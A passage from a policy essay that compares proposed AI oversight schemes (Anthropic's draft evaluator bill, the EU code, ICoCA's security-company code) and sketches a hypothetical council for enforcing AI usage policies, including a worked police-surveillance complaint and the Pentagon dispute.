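In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asked Congress to require developers to publish regular risk reports and engage at least one "qualified independent evaluator". In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had drafted from this proposal and shown to a few congressional offices.

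*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the bill's terms. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check developers' models. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. To block a model, Commerce would have to persuade a federal court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model, and the bill would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

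Critics objected most to the evaluators. Hashim (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that evaluators could certify themselves without a licence or any standards to meet, whereas the FRONTIER Act sets requirements for them. Bullock predicted that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

The reports of lax certifiers in the security industry support Bullock's prediction. The payment rule in Anthropic's draft would not solve this, because a developer does not need to pay for a favourable result if it can choose an evaluator known for giving one.

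Licensing also has limits, because a regulator that issued licences now would have little to test applicants on. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank, reviewed a proposed federal framework that included audits and would make federal purchasing depend on safety requirements. It found that the main requirements relied on evaluation methods and certified assessors that do not yet exist, and it warned about the order in which the government would have to put them in place.

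This would be a fair argument for registering evaluators first and licensing them later, once there are methods to test. But Anthropic's draft rules out licensing them later because, as Hashim notes, it never lets Commerce set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Only another act of Congress could tighten the rules, and the states would meanwhile have lost some of their own powers.

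Hashim also criticised the court procedure. Judges would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer and its users. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that they would not have to weigh the harm of leaving it on the market. Anthropic would understandably want an independent court between itself and a hostile official after what happened in February and March, but the bill would give every other developer the same protection, including one that deserved to lose its case.

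Hashim credits the draft with good provisions on company security and on models that escape containment. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft put the June ideas into legislative language and left out some that the company would ultimately like to see in law (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI policy, was not reassured, because he thinks a company shows what it would settle for when it circulates a bill.

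The draft's reported terms deal with catastrophic risk from a model. They would not resolve the dispute that had hurt Anthropic so badly, because the Defense Department could still demand that a developer permit any lawful use. They also would not give a person harmed by a developer's customer anywhere to complain.

### Amodei's November outline

A few weeks later, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of development as a whole. The government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

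The embedded evaluators would work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Anthropic has already begun working with some. The Association, by contrast, took months to reach North Mara and relies heavily on companies' own written assessments. An evaluator on site can see whether staff follow a procedure on an ordinary day, which a visiting auditor rarely can. The arrangement is voluntary for now, so a company that dislikes what its evaluators find could end it.

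Amodei expects voluntary steps to spread because companies compete for staff, whereas in the security industry the pressure came from clients. He tells new recruits to let the firms they turned down know which practice made them choose Anthropic, and he reports that those firms usually become more interested in that practice. He calls this a "race to the top". His evidence is his own observation, and he has an interest in the conclusion, but the mechanism is plausible because AI researchers are scarce and many care about safety.

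The dispute with the Pentagon is a counterexample, because OpenAI signed its own deal even though some of its employees sided with Anthropic. A practice that does little harm to a company's business can spread through recruitment, but one that loses the company its largest government customer evidently needs more support.

An embedded evaluator with broad enough access could check how a developer enforces its usage policy. Under Amodei's principles, evaluators instead watch for dangerous capabilities and for development that moves too fast.

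### The Association turns to technology

The Association, by contrast, already regulates conduct towards outsiders, and its members have been adopting more technology. ICoCA's policy brief *Ensuring Responsible Security in the Digital Age* (2025) reports that by 2024 all of its member and affiliate companies advertised at least one digital service, up from 68.5% two years earlier. Nearly 70% of the 64 certified companies it counted offered surveillance or remote monitoring, and the number selling cybersecurity had risen from 10 to 25.

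The brief found that most of these companies lack the ability and knowledge to use advanced technology responsibly. In November 2024 the Association and ICT4Peace, a Geneva think tank, had published a toolkit to help them, with funding from the Swiss foreign ministry (ICoCA's *Toolkit Launch*). The toolkit, which is only guidance, contains 12 tools on subjects such as responsible data collection and storage (ICT4Peace).

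The brief also argues that technology companies offering security services already fall under the Code's definition. The Code applies to any company whose business includes security services, "irrespective of how such company describes itself", and the brief counts intelligence, surveillance and cybersecurity among those services. It mentions SpaceX and Palantir as technology companies that offer security products and services. However, the Code's rules bind only companies that join.

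Article 25 is the important provision for usage policies because it requires companies to take reasonable steps to ensure that clients do not use their goods and services to violate human rights. The brief applies this to surveillance data that a company collects and a client then abuses. It also describes how Frontex, the EU's border agency, hires companies to fly drones over the Mediterranean. The footage reaches Libya's coast guard, which uses it to intercept migrants at sea and take them back against their will to a country where many are locked up and mistreated. Under Article 25, a drone company could not simply respond that the client decides how to use the footage.

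An AI developer that joined and accepted this reading would owe the Association a duty to take reasonable steps against misuse by its customers, and staff could examine whether it had done so. None of the AI schemes contains a duty that broad. A developer could object that it does not sell security services. That objection would be strong for an ordinary chatbot subscription but weak for Claude Gov, which the Defense Department could use to analyse foreign intelligence.

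The Association is much less confident than the brief suggests. At a workshop in Geneva on 26 March 2025, 20 experts discussed how to adapt the Code. ICoCA's *Technology, Accountability and Governance* reports their concern that the Code's definition of security services may be too narrow, because it doesn't mention technology services such as app developers and cloud providers. They were also concerned that the Code focuses on the use of a service and leaves out most of a product's development. The AI schemes do nearly the opposite, focusing on development and leaving out most of the use.

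The participants considered a full revision of the Code, as well as lighter changes such as adding technical terms to existing articles or updating the indicators that show whether a company complies. They also discussed whether to pursue technology companies at all by "forcing" them into the Code's framework. Technology also changes faster than an association can amend its rules, and the Code went 11 years before its first revision.

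Under its strategic plan, ICoCA aims to write technology standards into the Code by 2030. In November 2025 the Association said it would continue considering a revision and prioritize building its capacity to monitor technology companies. Students at the Geneva Graduate Institute, working with the Association, recommended also covering companies that test warfare technology in conflict zones while supplying military aid to one side. The brief lists a route for technology companies to join as something still to be created.

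Even if technology companies could join the Association, they would need a reason to. The workshop report acknowledges that companies do not yet see technology as a serious risk to their reputation and that the Association has to explain what they would gain. Iraqi security firms joined because tenders required it. So far the customers of AI developers have not demanded anything similar, and the largest customer has used its purchasing power to remove restrictions. The Association would also need staff who could examine an AI developer's monitoring systems, and it already struggles to visit its existing members.

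### What no scheme covers

| | EU code of practice | California's SB 813 | Anthropic's draft bill | The Association's Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules | Independent experts, under the AI Act | A state agency for verifiers, who propose their own methods | Congress, with no standards for evaluators | Companies, governments and civil society |
| Who checks | The AI Office | A verifier, if the developer hires one | An evaluator, whom the developer may pay | Outside auditors and the Association's staff |
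| Who can complain | Firms that build on the model, staff and copyright holders | No public route | No public route reported | People whom a member harms |
| Main sanction | Fines under the Act | Loss of status for the verifier only | A court order blocking the model | Suspension or expulsion |
| Customers' use of models | Copyright directly, the gravest misuse indirectly | Only if an audit covers it | Catastrophic risks only | Possibly, under Article 25, if a developer joins |

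None of these schemes certifies that a developer enforces its usage policy. The EU comes closest for catastrophic misuse, since the AI Office can investigate how a developer reduces the risk, but the Office does not issue a certificate that customers or the public could rely on. For ordinary misuse, such as automated decisions without human review, nobody outside the company checks whether it looks for violations or acts on them.

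None of these schemes accepts outsiders' complaints that a customer broke a developer's rules. The AI Office's public tool accepts complaints about some harmful systems, but a complaint can lead to a penalty only if the conduct is also illegal under the Act. A usage policy is most useful to outsiders where it prohibits more than the law does, but in those cases they can complain only to the developer.

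The largest omission concerns governments as customers. The EU's law excludes military use, and the American plans focus on what a model might do by itself or in the hands of a terrorist. One proposal, from Senate Democrats including Adam Schiff, would address this by writing Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance into law, so that they would no longer depend on the word of the Pentagon or of AI executives (Feiner (2026), in *Senate Democrats are trying to ‘codify’ Anthropic’s red lines on autonomous weapons*). Such a law would bind the Pentagon whichever developer it bought from. But congressional sources told Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, that the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027 was a different one, by Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune.

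## What would carry over to AI use restrictions

The International Code regulates what a security company's own staff do. If a guard shoots a bystander, the company that promised to follow the Code can dismiss him. An AI usage policy instead regulates the developer's customers, who have made promises only to the developer and may be far larger than it. An association that copied the Code exactly would check whether Anthropic's employees behave well, which would not help a tenant rejected by a landlord's software.

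An AI association could more usefully certify that a developer looks for misuse by its customers and acts when it finds some. Article 25 of the Code already takes this form, requiring companies to take reasonable steps to stop clients abusing their services. But enforcement would be less direct. The security Association puts pressure on a company to discipline its own guards, whereas an AI association would have to press a developer to discipline a customer such as a landlord, a police force or a defence ministry, and a ministry can punish the developer in return.

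### Which industry AI developers resemble

Security companies may not be the best comparison. Yiokasti Mouratidi's *Outsourcing Military AI to Private Tech Companies* compares firms that supply AI to armed forces with security companies, arms makers and social media companies.

No treaty directly binds either security companies or AI firms, and both work under voluntary rules that rest on states' legal duties. AI also resembles a service more than a product, because someone has to monitor and retrain a model as a war changes, which brings the supplier's engineers into military work. There is some precedent for this, since IBM reportedly posted 250 employees to Southeast Asia during the Vietnam War to install and maintain data-processing equipment for the US military. Mouratidi stresses that AI firms, unlike security companies, do not use force. Their choices of data and design shape what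 commanders see, and only engineers working close to the fighting could plausibly count as taking part in it.

That comparison helps in deciding who answers for a badly designed targeting system, but it is less useful for a usage policy. A security company knows, or can find out, what its guards did, whereas Anthropic supplied Claude Gov and could not see the prompts.

Arms makers face export controls, and states must review whether new weapons are lawful. Mouratidi doubts that this approach transfers well to AI, because AI consists of algorithms, data and models that commercial and public bodies in several countries produce together, and it keeps changing after the sale. Militaries recognised early on that "you don't buy AI like you buy ammunition". But according to Masnick (2026), the Trump administration put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June 2026 after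 learning of a way round their safeguards, and the company shut off access to both. This weakens the objection, since a government can evidently treat a model like a weapon. However, export controls restrict who may have a product without limiting what a lawful buyer may do with it, and in this case the government that applied them was also the customer whose uses Anthropic had tried to limit.

Social media companies write and enforce speech rules for enormous numbers of people. Mouratidi suggests asking whether technology companies now make law as well as follow it, and warns that their everyday practices could become the accepted meaning of legal compliance. Meta even created an Oversight Board to review its content decisions. The comparison fits Anthropic's public usage policy well, because one company writes the rules, watches for breaches and suspends offenders. It is a poor fit for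 a customer like the Pentagon, which can bar a supplier from government work, a power no ordinary Facebook user has over Meta. AI misuse is also harder for its victims to trace, since someone defamed by a post can usually find it, while a tenant rejected with a model's help sees neither the prompt nor the answer.

An AI scheme therefore needs one set of arrangements for customers whom the developer can monitor and suspend, and another for governments on closed networks, where only a public body has enough access.

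### A common standard

Each developer now writes its own list of forbidden uses and can shorten it. Google, Meta and OpenAI all banned military use of their models and later dropped the bans, according to the Belfer Center's *Code Command and Conflict* (2025). A common standard would need a minimum list that no member could shorten alone, and definitions that work in practice. A ban on "mass surveillance", for example, would have to specify how many people must be watched for it to apply, whether it covers data an agency bought legally, and what difference a warrant makes.

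The same standard would have to set out the developer's own duties, such as how much traffic it must monitor, how quickly its staff must review an alert and when they must warn the authorities. The Code's detailed rules on incident reports are a good model for these duties.

Only a handful of companies make the strongest AI models, whereas hundreds of security companies signed the Code. These few developers can all meet in one room, and everyone can see who is missing. But each absence also does more damage, because one leading developer outside the scheme could supply every customer the others turned away.

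Competition law is another obstacle, because an agreement among rivals to refuse certain customers may be an illegal boycott. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill. Developers would need an exemption that covered agreed limits on use, or a government would have to adopt the limits itself.

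The UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) and its human rights office are already preparing voluntary industry guidelines for military AI with governments, companies and civil society, much as Switzerland and DCAF did for the Code. UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* lists Microsoft and Hitachi America among its contributors, while others chose not to be listed publicly. Chinese, American and other experts spent two years on another draft, the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *Code of conduct on artificial intelligence in military systems*.

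Governments are less united than they were at Montreux. *Struggle for Rules for AI Use in War* (Ermert, 2026) reports that only 35 of the 80 states at a 2026 conference in Spain signed the conference's recommendations on military AI, and that the United States and China did not sign. The Montreux Document began with 17 states, but both countries were among them. None of these drafts deals with landlords, employers or the police.

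### Certification

The Association's certificate lasts three years. Anthropic introduced Mythos in April 2026 and released Mythos 5 in June, so a three-year certificate for a model would be out of date within months. The D.C. Circuit majority made a related point against Anthropic, that it trains each new version afresh and the Defense Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny).

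One solution is to check the company and the model on different schedules. A developer's monitoring team, sanctions records and appeals procedure change slowly enough for a yearly audit against a management-system standard. Each new model would need a short test before release to show that its safeguards still work. The declaration from the Spanish conference, published by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, recommends tying military AI systems to defined uses for which they have been tested. Civilian buyers would also learn more from a certificate that named the tested uses than from one that called the model responsible.

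Auditors of AI developers could get much better evidence than auditors of security companies, who could not have staged an attack on a Blackwater convoy to see whether the guards held their fire. AI auditors could open accounts under false names, attempt forbidden uses and time how long the developer took to notice. They could also pick a hundred alerts at random and check what staff did about each.

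The logs that auditors would search contain customers' medical questions and trade secrets. Auditors would have to work under strict confidentiality rules, or watch while the developer's staff ran the searches. A developer might also keep fewer logs if it knew that outsiders would read them, so the standard would have to set a minimum for what developers keep.

None of this works from outside a classified network. The Institute for Human Rights and Business has urged Anthropic to explain how its systems were used in the war with Iran and to publish what it finds, as Microsoft recently did after investigating the use of its technology (*Anthropic's line in the sand*). If the work ran on Claude Gov, Anthropic could not answer from its own records. The evidence may still exist, because Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt. An auditor with a security clearance could read the scores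 and the prompts behind them, then tell the association only how many breaches there were and whether the department had corrected them.

The small number of developers also makes auditors less independent. An auditor with only four clients might go out of business if it fails one and loses the work, while an auditor with 50 could survive the loss. The association could reduce the pressure to pass clients by assigning auditors itself and rotating them.

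### Complaints

The security Association received nine complaints in 2025, even though people harmed by guards have at least seen a uniform or a vehicle. Someone harmed through an AI model may have only a letter from, for example, a landlord. Even if she suspects that software was involved, the landlord can refer her to the firm that sold it, and that firm can refer her to the developer.

To address part of this problem, *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) proposes that governments keep public inventories of their AI systems, link complaints to a system through a shared identifier, and list the party responsible for each kind of harm. Some inventories already exist, including Maryland's, which lists 75 uses, and Connecticut's, which lists 31 systems.

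These inventories cover only public bodies. For private decisions, the identifier could be included in the notice to the person affected. Anthropic already requires its customers to disclose that AI played a part in decisions such as tenant screening, so adding a product number would take little extra work. But a landlord who ignores the current rule would ignore the new one too. An AI association should therefore accept a complaint that names only the person or body that made the decision, and work out for itself which product was used.

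### Purchasing rules

The security certificate was valuable because clients wanted guards who would not embarrass them. A customer that asks for strict limits on AI is mostly restricting itself, so ordinary demand will not be enough to make an AI certificate valuable. Some firms that build products on a model might want a certificate to reassure their own customers, but a police force that wants to watch protesters has no reason to ask for one.

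The body that funds or oversees the customer has more reason than the customer to impose conditions. A parliament could make a police force buy only from certified developers, and a ministry could attach conditions to its grants. These would have to bind the buyer as well as the supplier, with duties to list the system publicly, keep logs and answer complaints. Without them, a customer can use its purchasing power to remove limits, as the Pentagon did. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) points out that restrictions on how buyers use a technology are extremely common, but a buyer who dislikes one seller's terms can look for another.

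### Sanctions

A developer can suspend an ordinary customer within minutes, much faster than the State Department ever acted against Blackwater, but the customer can then open an account with a competitor. If the leading developers shared their suspensions, the sanction would hurt far more than expulsion from the security Association. It would also be dangerous, because a business could lose almost every leading model in one day on a single company's suspicion. Shared suspensions would need a higher standard of proof than Anthropic's current policy requires, a hearing, and a quick appeal.

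The AI association would also need some power over developers. Removing a certificate matters only if buyers or the law require one. The security Association can expel almost any company with little loss of income, but if five developers shared the AI association's costs equally, expelling one would cut its income by a fifth. The developers would have to pay a fixed levy years in advance, or governments would have to cover the gap.

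Public authorities have stronger tools. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the EU's AI Act lets them order a provider to withdraw a system or restrict access to it and, in some circumstances, ask other companies to cut off the interface customers use to reach it. An association could use a developer's records to find the breach and leave the heaviest sanctions to the authorities.

### Open-weight models

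All of these functions depend on the developer controlling access to the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, where the developer has no account to suspend and no log to read. A police force that loses access to Claude could install such a model the same week.

Volunteers have not filled the gap. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) examined Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, and found only 15 discussions in which users reported an alleged breach of the EU's AI Act. One person opened ten of them. Other users reported that person for spam in three cases, and the models' owners hid two of the discussions. The alleged breaches concerned the models on the site, so even many more reports would provide little evidence of how people use the models after downloading them.

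People who avoid a usage policy by running a model on their own computer are like security companies that never joined the Association, but staying outside is easier for them. Wagner needed recruits, weapons and a government patron, whereas they need a computer and some skill. Most businesses will probably keep using hosted models for convenience, so a scheme could still cover a large share of ordinary misuse. It would miss determined users, including intelligence agencies and criminals.

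An association could ask developers to test an open model more strictly before release, since they cannot correct it afterwards, and could ask cloud companies to enforce rules on the models they host. Neither measure would govern how someone uses a model on a private server. A law on the user would, at least in principle, because a law that bars a police force from tracking protesters applies whatever model it uses. Open models are also an argument against a very long list of prohibitions, since each extra rule gives some customers another reason to switch to a model nobody monitors.

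### Lubin's three changes to the Code

Developers could also join the existing Association if it revised its Code to suit them. Lubin's *AI Broke the Code* proposes three changes. Both that paper and ICoCA's *Private Security in the Digital Era* start from the premise that rules from the 2000s lag behind the technology.

Lubin would first define security services by their effects. The present definition lists intelligence and surveillance, but he thinks it still assumes armed people on the ground. His example is Anduril, an American defence company whose Lattice software combines data from many sensors to detect threats without human help. Some of its business may fall under the Code, but there is a large grey area where the same product serves commercial, police and military customers. Cloud companies, satellite operators and data centres are also in this grey area.

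The Association's policy brief already counts some technology firms as security companies, which is a partial answer. An effects test could also cover too many companies, since almost any cloud company affects security somewhere and an association with a dozen staff could not supervise them all. For a general-purpose model, applying the Code to particular contracts would be more practical, so that it covered Claude Gov but not a student's subscription.

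His second change would add duties at the design stage. Article 25 covers how clients use a service, but Lubin argues that by then designers have made thousands of choices that determine how a tool behaves and whether anyone can audit it. He finds support for this change in the same article, which also forbids services "derived from" violations. On his reading, the Association might already be able to demand that a company delete a model trained on unlawfully collected data.

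Design duties make sense for a surveillance tower because its maker knows what it is for, but the maker of a general-purpose model does not know most of its uses. The EU also already regulates part of such a model's development. American developers face a further problem because the D.C. Circuit treated restrictions trained into Claude as part of a security risk. Requiring a company to delete a model seems unrealistic for a voluntary body, since most companies would resign rather than destroy an expensive product. Deletion could work if a court or regulator ordered it and the Association supplied the evidence.

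Lubin's third change concerns digital rights in war. The treaties on armed conflict contain little on privacy and data protection, and human rights law lets governments limit privacy for national security. Article 23 of the Code rules out national security as an excuse for crimes, but not for lesser intrusions. Privacy International's *Statement for Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) starts from the opposite position, that human rights law already applies throughout an AI system's life, in peace and in war. If that is right, enforcement is a bigger problem than missing rules.

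Privacy International's point is sound, but an engineer could not use it to decide whether analysing a city's location records is proportionate. The Association's toolkit helps somewhat by advising companies to collect only the data they need, delete it on a schedule, inform the people they watch and have outsiders audit the system. The Code could make that advice obligatory without settling what the treaties mean.

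Lubin ends his article by asking whether governments should outsource some of this work at all. The March 2025 draft of the UN instrument would ban hiring companies for combat, detention and interrogation. Earlier versions also ruled out intelligence collection and police powers. Under those versions, a developer's usage policy would have mattered much less, because the government could not have outsourced the work.

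### A complaint about police surveillance

Suppose that developers, governments and civil society groups set up a new body, the Council, with the following rules.

| Function | The Council's rule |
|---|---|
| Votes | Each group elects four of 12 directors, and no group can stop a vote by staying away |
| Standard | A short list of banned uses, including files on people for lawful political activity and tracking without individual legal authority |
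| Certification | A yearly audit of each developer, and a safeguard test for every new model |
| Records | Developers keep logs from public bodies' accounts for a year |
| Customers | Public bodies list their systems, accept the Council's decisions and let harmed people enforce the contract |
| Judgement | A panel of three people with no ties to the parties |
| Funding | A levy on developers, fixed for five years |

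A state law requires the state's police forces to follow the customer rules. In one city, a woman who organises tenants' protests learns during a police interview that officers know which meetings she attended and who sat next to her. She suspects they used software but cannot name it.

She files a complaint with the help of a local civil liberties group. The form has fields for the public body, the date and what happened. In the first week, the Council's staff look up the police force in the state's inventory. One entry, a research assistant from a small software company, has an identifier that leads to models from two developers. The Council tells both developers to preserve that account's records without naming her, so neither the force nor the software company learns who complained.

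By the third week she has agreed to a search for her name. One developer finds nothing, but the other finds that, over six weeks, users of the force's account asked the developer's model to combine social media posts, number-plate sightings and photographs of 60 people who had attended housing protests. The developer's monitoring system had flagged several of the requests, but nobody had reviewed the alerts. The developer switches off the research assistant but leaves on a separate account that the force uses to translate emergency calls.

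The force replies that it was investigating an arson attack and shows the panel a warrant for one suspect. The panel accepts the warrant but finds no legal authority for tracking the other 59 people, including the organiser. Three months after the complaint, it orders the force to delete the files, let an outside technician confirm the deletion, and notify everyone on the list except the suspect. The Council publishes the date, the names of the force and the developer, and the outcome, and refers possible crimes to the state's attorney general.

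The organiser can go to court if the force ignores the decision, because the purchase contract gives people in her position the right to enforce it. The contract also sets a fixed payment for each person the force unlawfully tracked. The developer has to review its backlog of alerts and then pass a check of a random sample. If it fails, it loses its certificate and the state's business.

Under the security Association's procedure, staff would probably have asked whether the software company had a fair grievance process and sent her there. In the EU she could complain to a national authority, but only about a breach of the AI Act.

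The example works because of the state law and the logs. If the force had used an open-weight model on its own server, both developers would have found nothing, and the complaint would have ended in the third week unless the law also made police keep records of their own systems. If the force had removed names from its requests and matched them up again afterwards, a search for the organiser's name would have missed her. Staff would have had to look for the pattern instead, and read many more of the force's unrelated requests to find it.

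The contract clause also has to survive cancellation, or the force could escape the decision by changing suppliers halfway through the case.

### The Pentagon dispute with a Council in place

Suppose the Council had existed before January 2026, with most leading developers as members. Suppose also that its list had included Anthropic's two limits, rewritten to protect other countries' citizens as well as Americans. The course of the dispute would then have depended on how far the United States had committed itself.

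With the United States outside the Council, Hegseth could still have ordered his officials to require any lawful use. Every member would then have had to refuse those terms or resign from the Council. In reality, Google, OpenAI and xAI had accepted such terms by late February, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Pushes Back on Pentagon Pressure to Loosen AI Use Restrictions*. Some members would probably have resigned, since most of the Code's early signatories disappeared when membership began to cost something. xAI, which accepted only one chapter of the EU's code, might never have joined, and the department would have needed only one outsider with a good enough model.

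If the members had all held firm, the department could have threatened every one of them. Judge Henderson's dissent warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. The department could not have excluded them all without settling for weaker models, but it might have asked the Justice Department to investigate a boycott.

A scheme that the United States did not join could have more effect in other countries. The Belfer Center notes that smaller states cannot afford to build their own models, so they license them from private companies. These states would have less power to make a developer drop a limit that its competitors also kept.

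With the United States inside the Council but free to ignore it, American officers would have helped write the limits. They could have settled in advance which drones count as autonomous. The rules could also have left every operational decision to the military and had a security-cleared panel review disputes later, so the complaint that commanders would have to phone Anthropic during a fight might never have arisen. Anthropic offered a similar clause, reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW 6*, that disclaimed any right to control or veto the department's lawful operational decisions.

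The public would also have had a text to read. In *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, Sarah Shoker writes that people know very little about AI companies' defence contracts. She led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years, and even she asks whether the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's limits or OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's.

But American membership of the Council would not have stopped Hegseth. The United States belonged to the security Association and still did not insist on certified guards in Gaza. ASIS International, which helped write PSC.1, notes that Congress has passed no law on AI in national security and that the department can change its own policy on autonomous weapons. A Secretary could have left the Council by memorandum and designated Anthropic the next day. Membership would probably have led to looser limits and a longer negotiation.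 It might also have made the punishment harder to justify, since the department would have been punishing a company for following rules that American officials had voted for.

A statute would have changed the dispute most. If Congress had banned both uses, "any lawful use" would have excluded them, and Anthropic could have signed. OpenAI and Google would have worked under the same limits, so no company would have lost its contract by refusing. The department could hardly have called a developer a security risk for declining work that the law forbade.

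Congress has made only partial progress on limiting military AI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes draft rules for the annual defence bill, which the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026. The rules would require that operators be able to supervise and stop an autonomous weapon, that the system record how it selected targets, and that the department track failures and near misses. They would also ban AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. But the draft largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons, which Anthropic's limit ruled out, and is less specific about domestic surveillance than competing Democratic proposals. In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) still urged Congress to put strong limits in the bill.

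Under that draft, the two sides would have disagreed less about weapons but nearly as much about surveillance. Anthropic would still have wanted a contract term stricter than the law, and Hegseth could have refused it.

The Council would have had a smaller role alongside a statute, mainly supplying definitions, test methods and auditors. PSC.1, which followed an order from Congress, is a precedent for that division of work. DCAF's *The Montreux Document and the International Code of Conduct* likewise treats the Code as a complement to regulation by states, which keep the primary responsibility.

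A statute also needs an agency able to apply it. The Senate draft would have the Pentagon's operational testing office check that autonomous systems work in realistic conditions, but the department's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.
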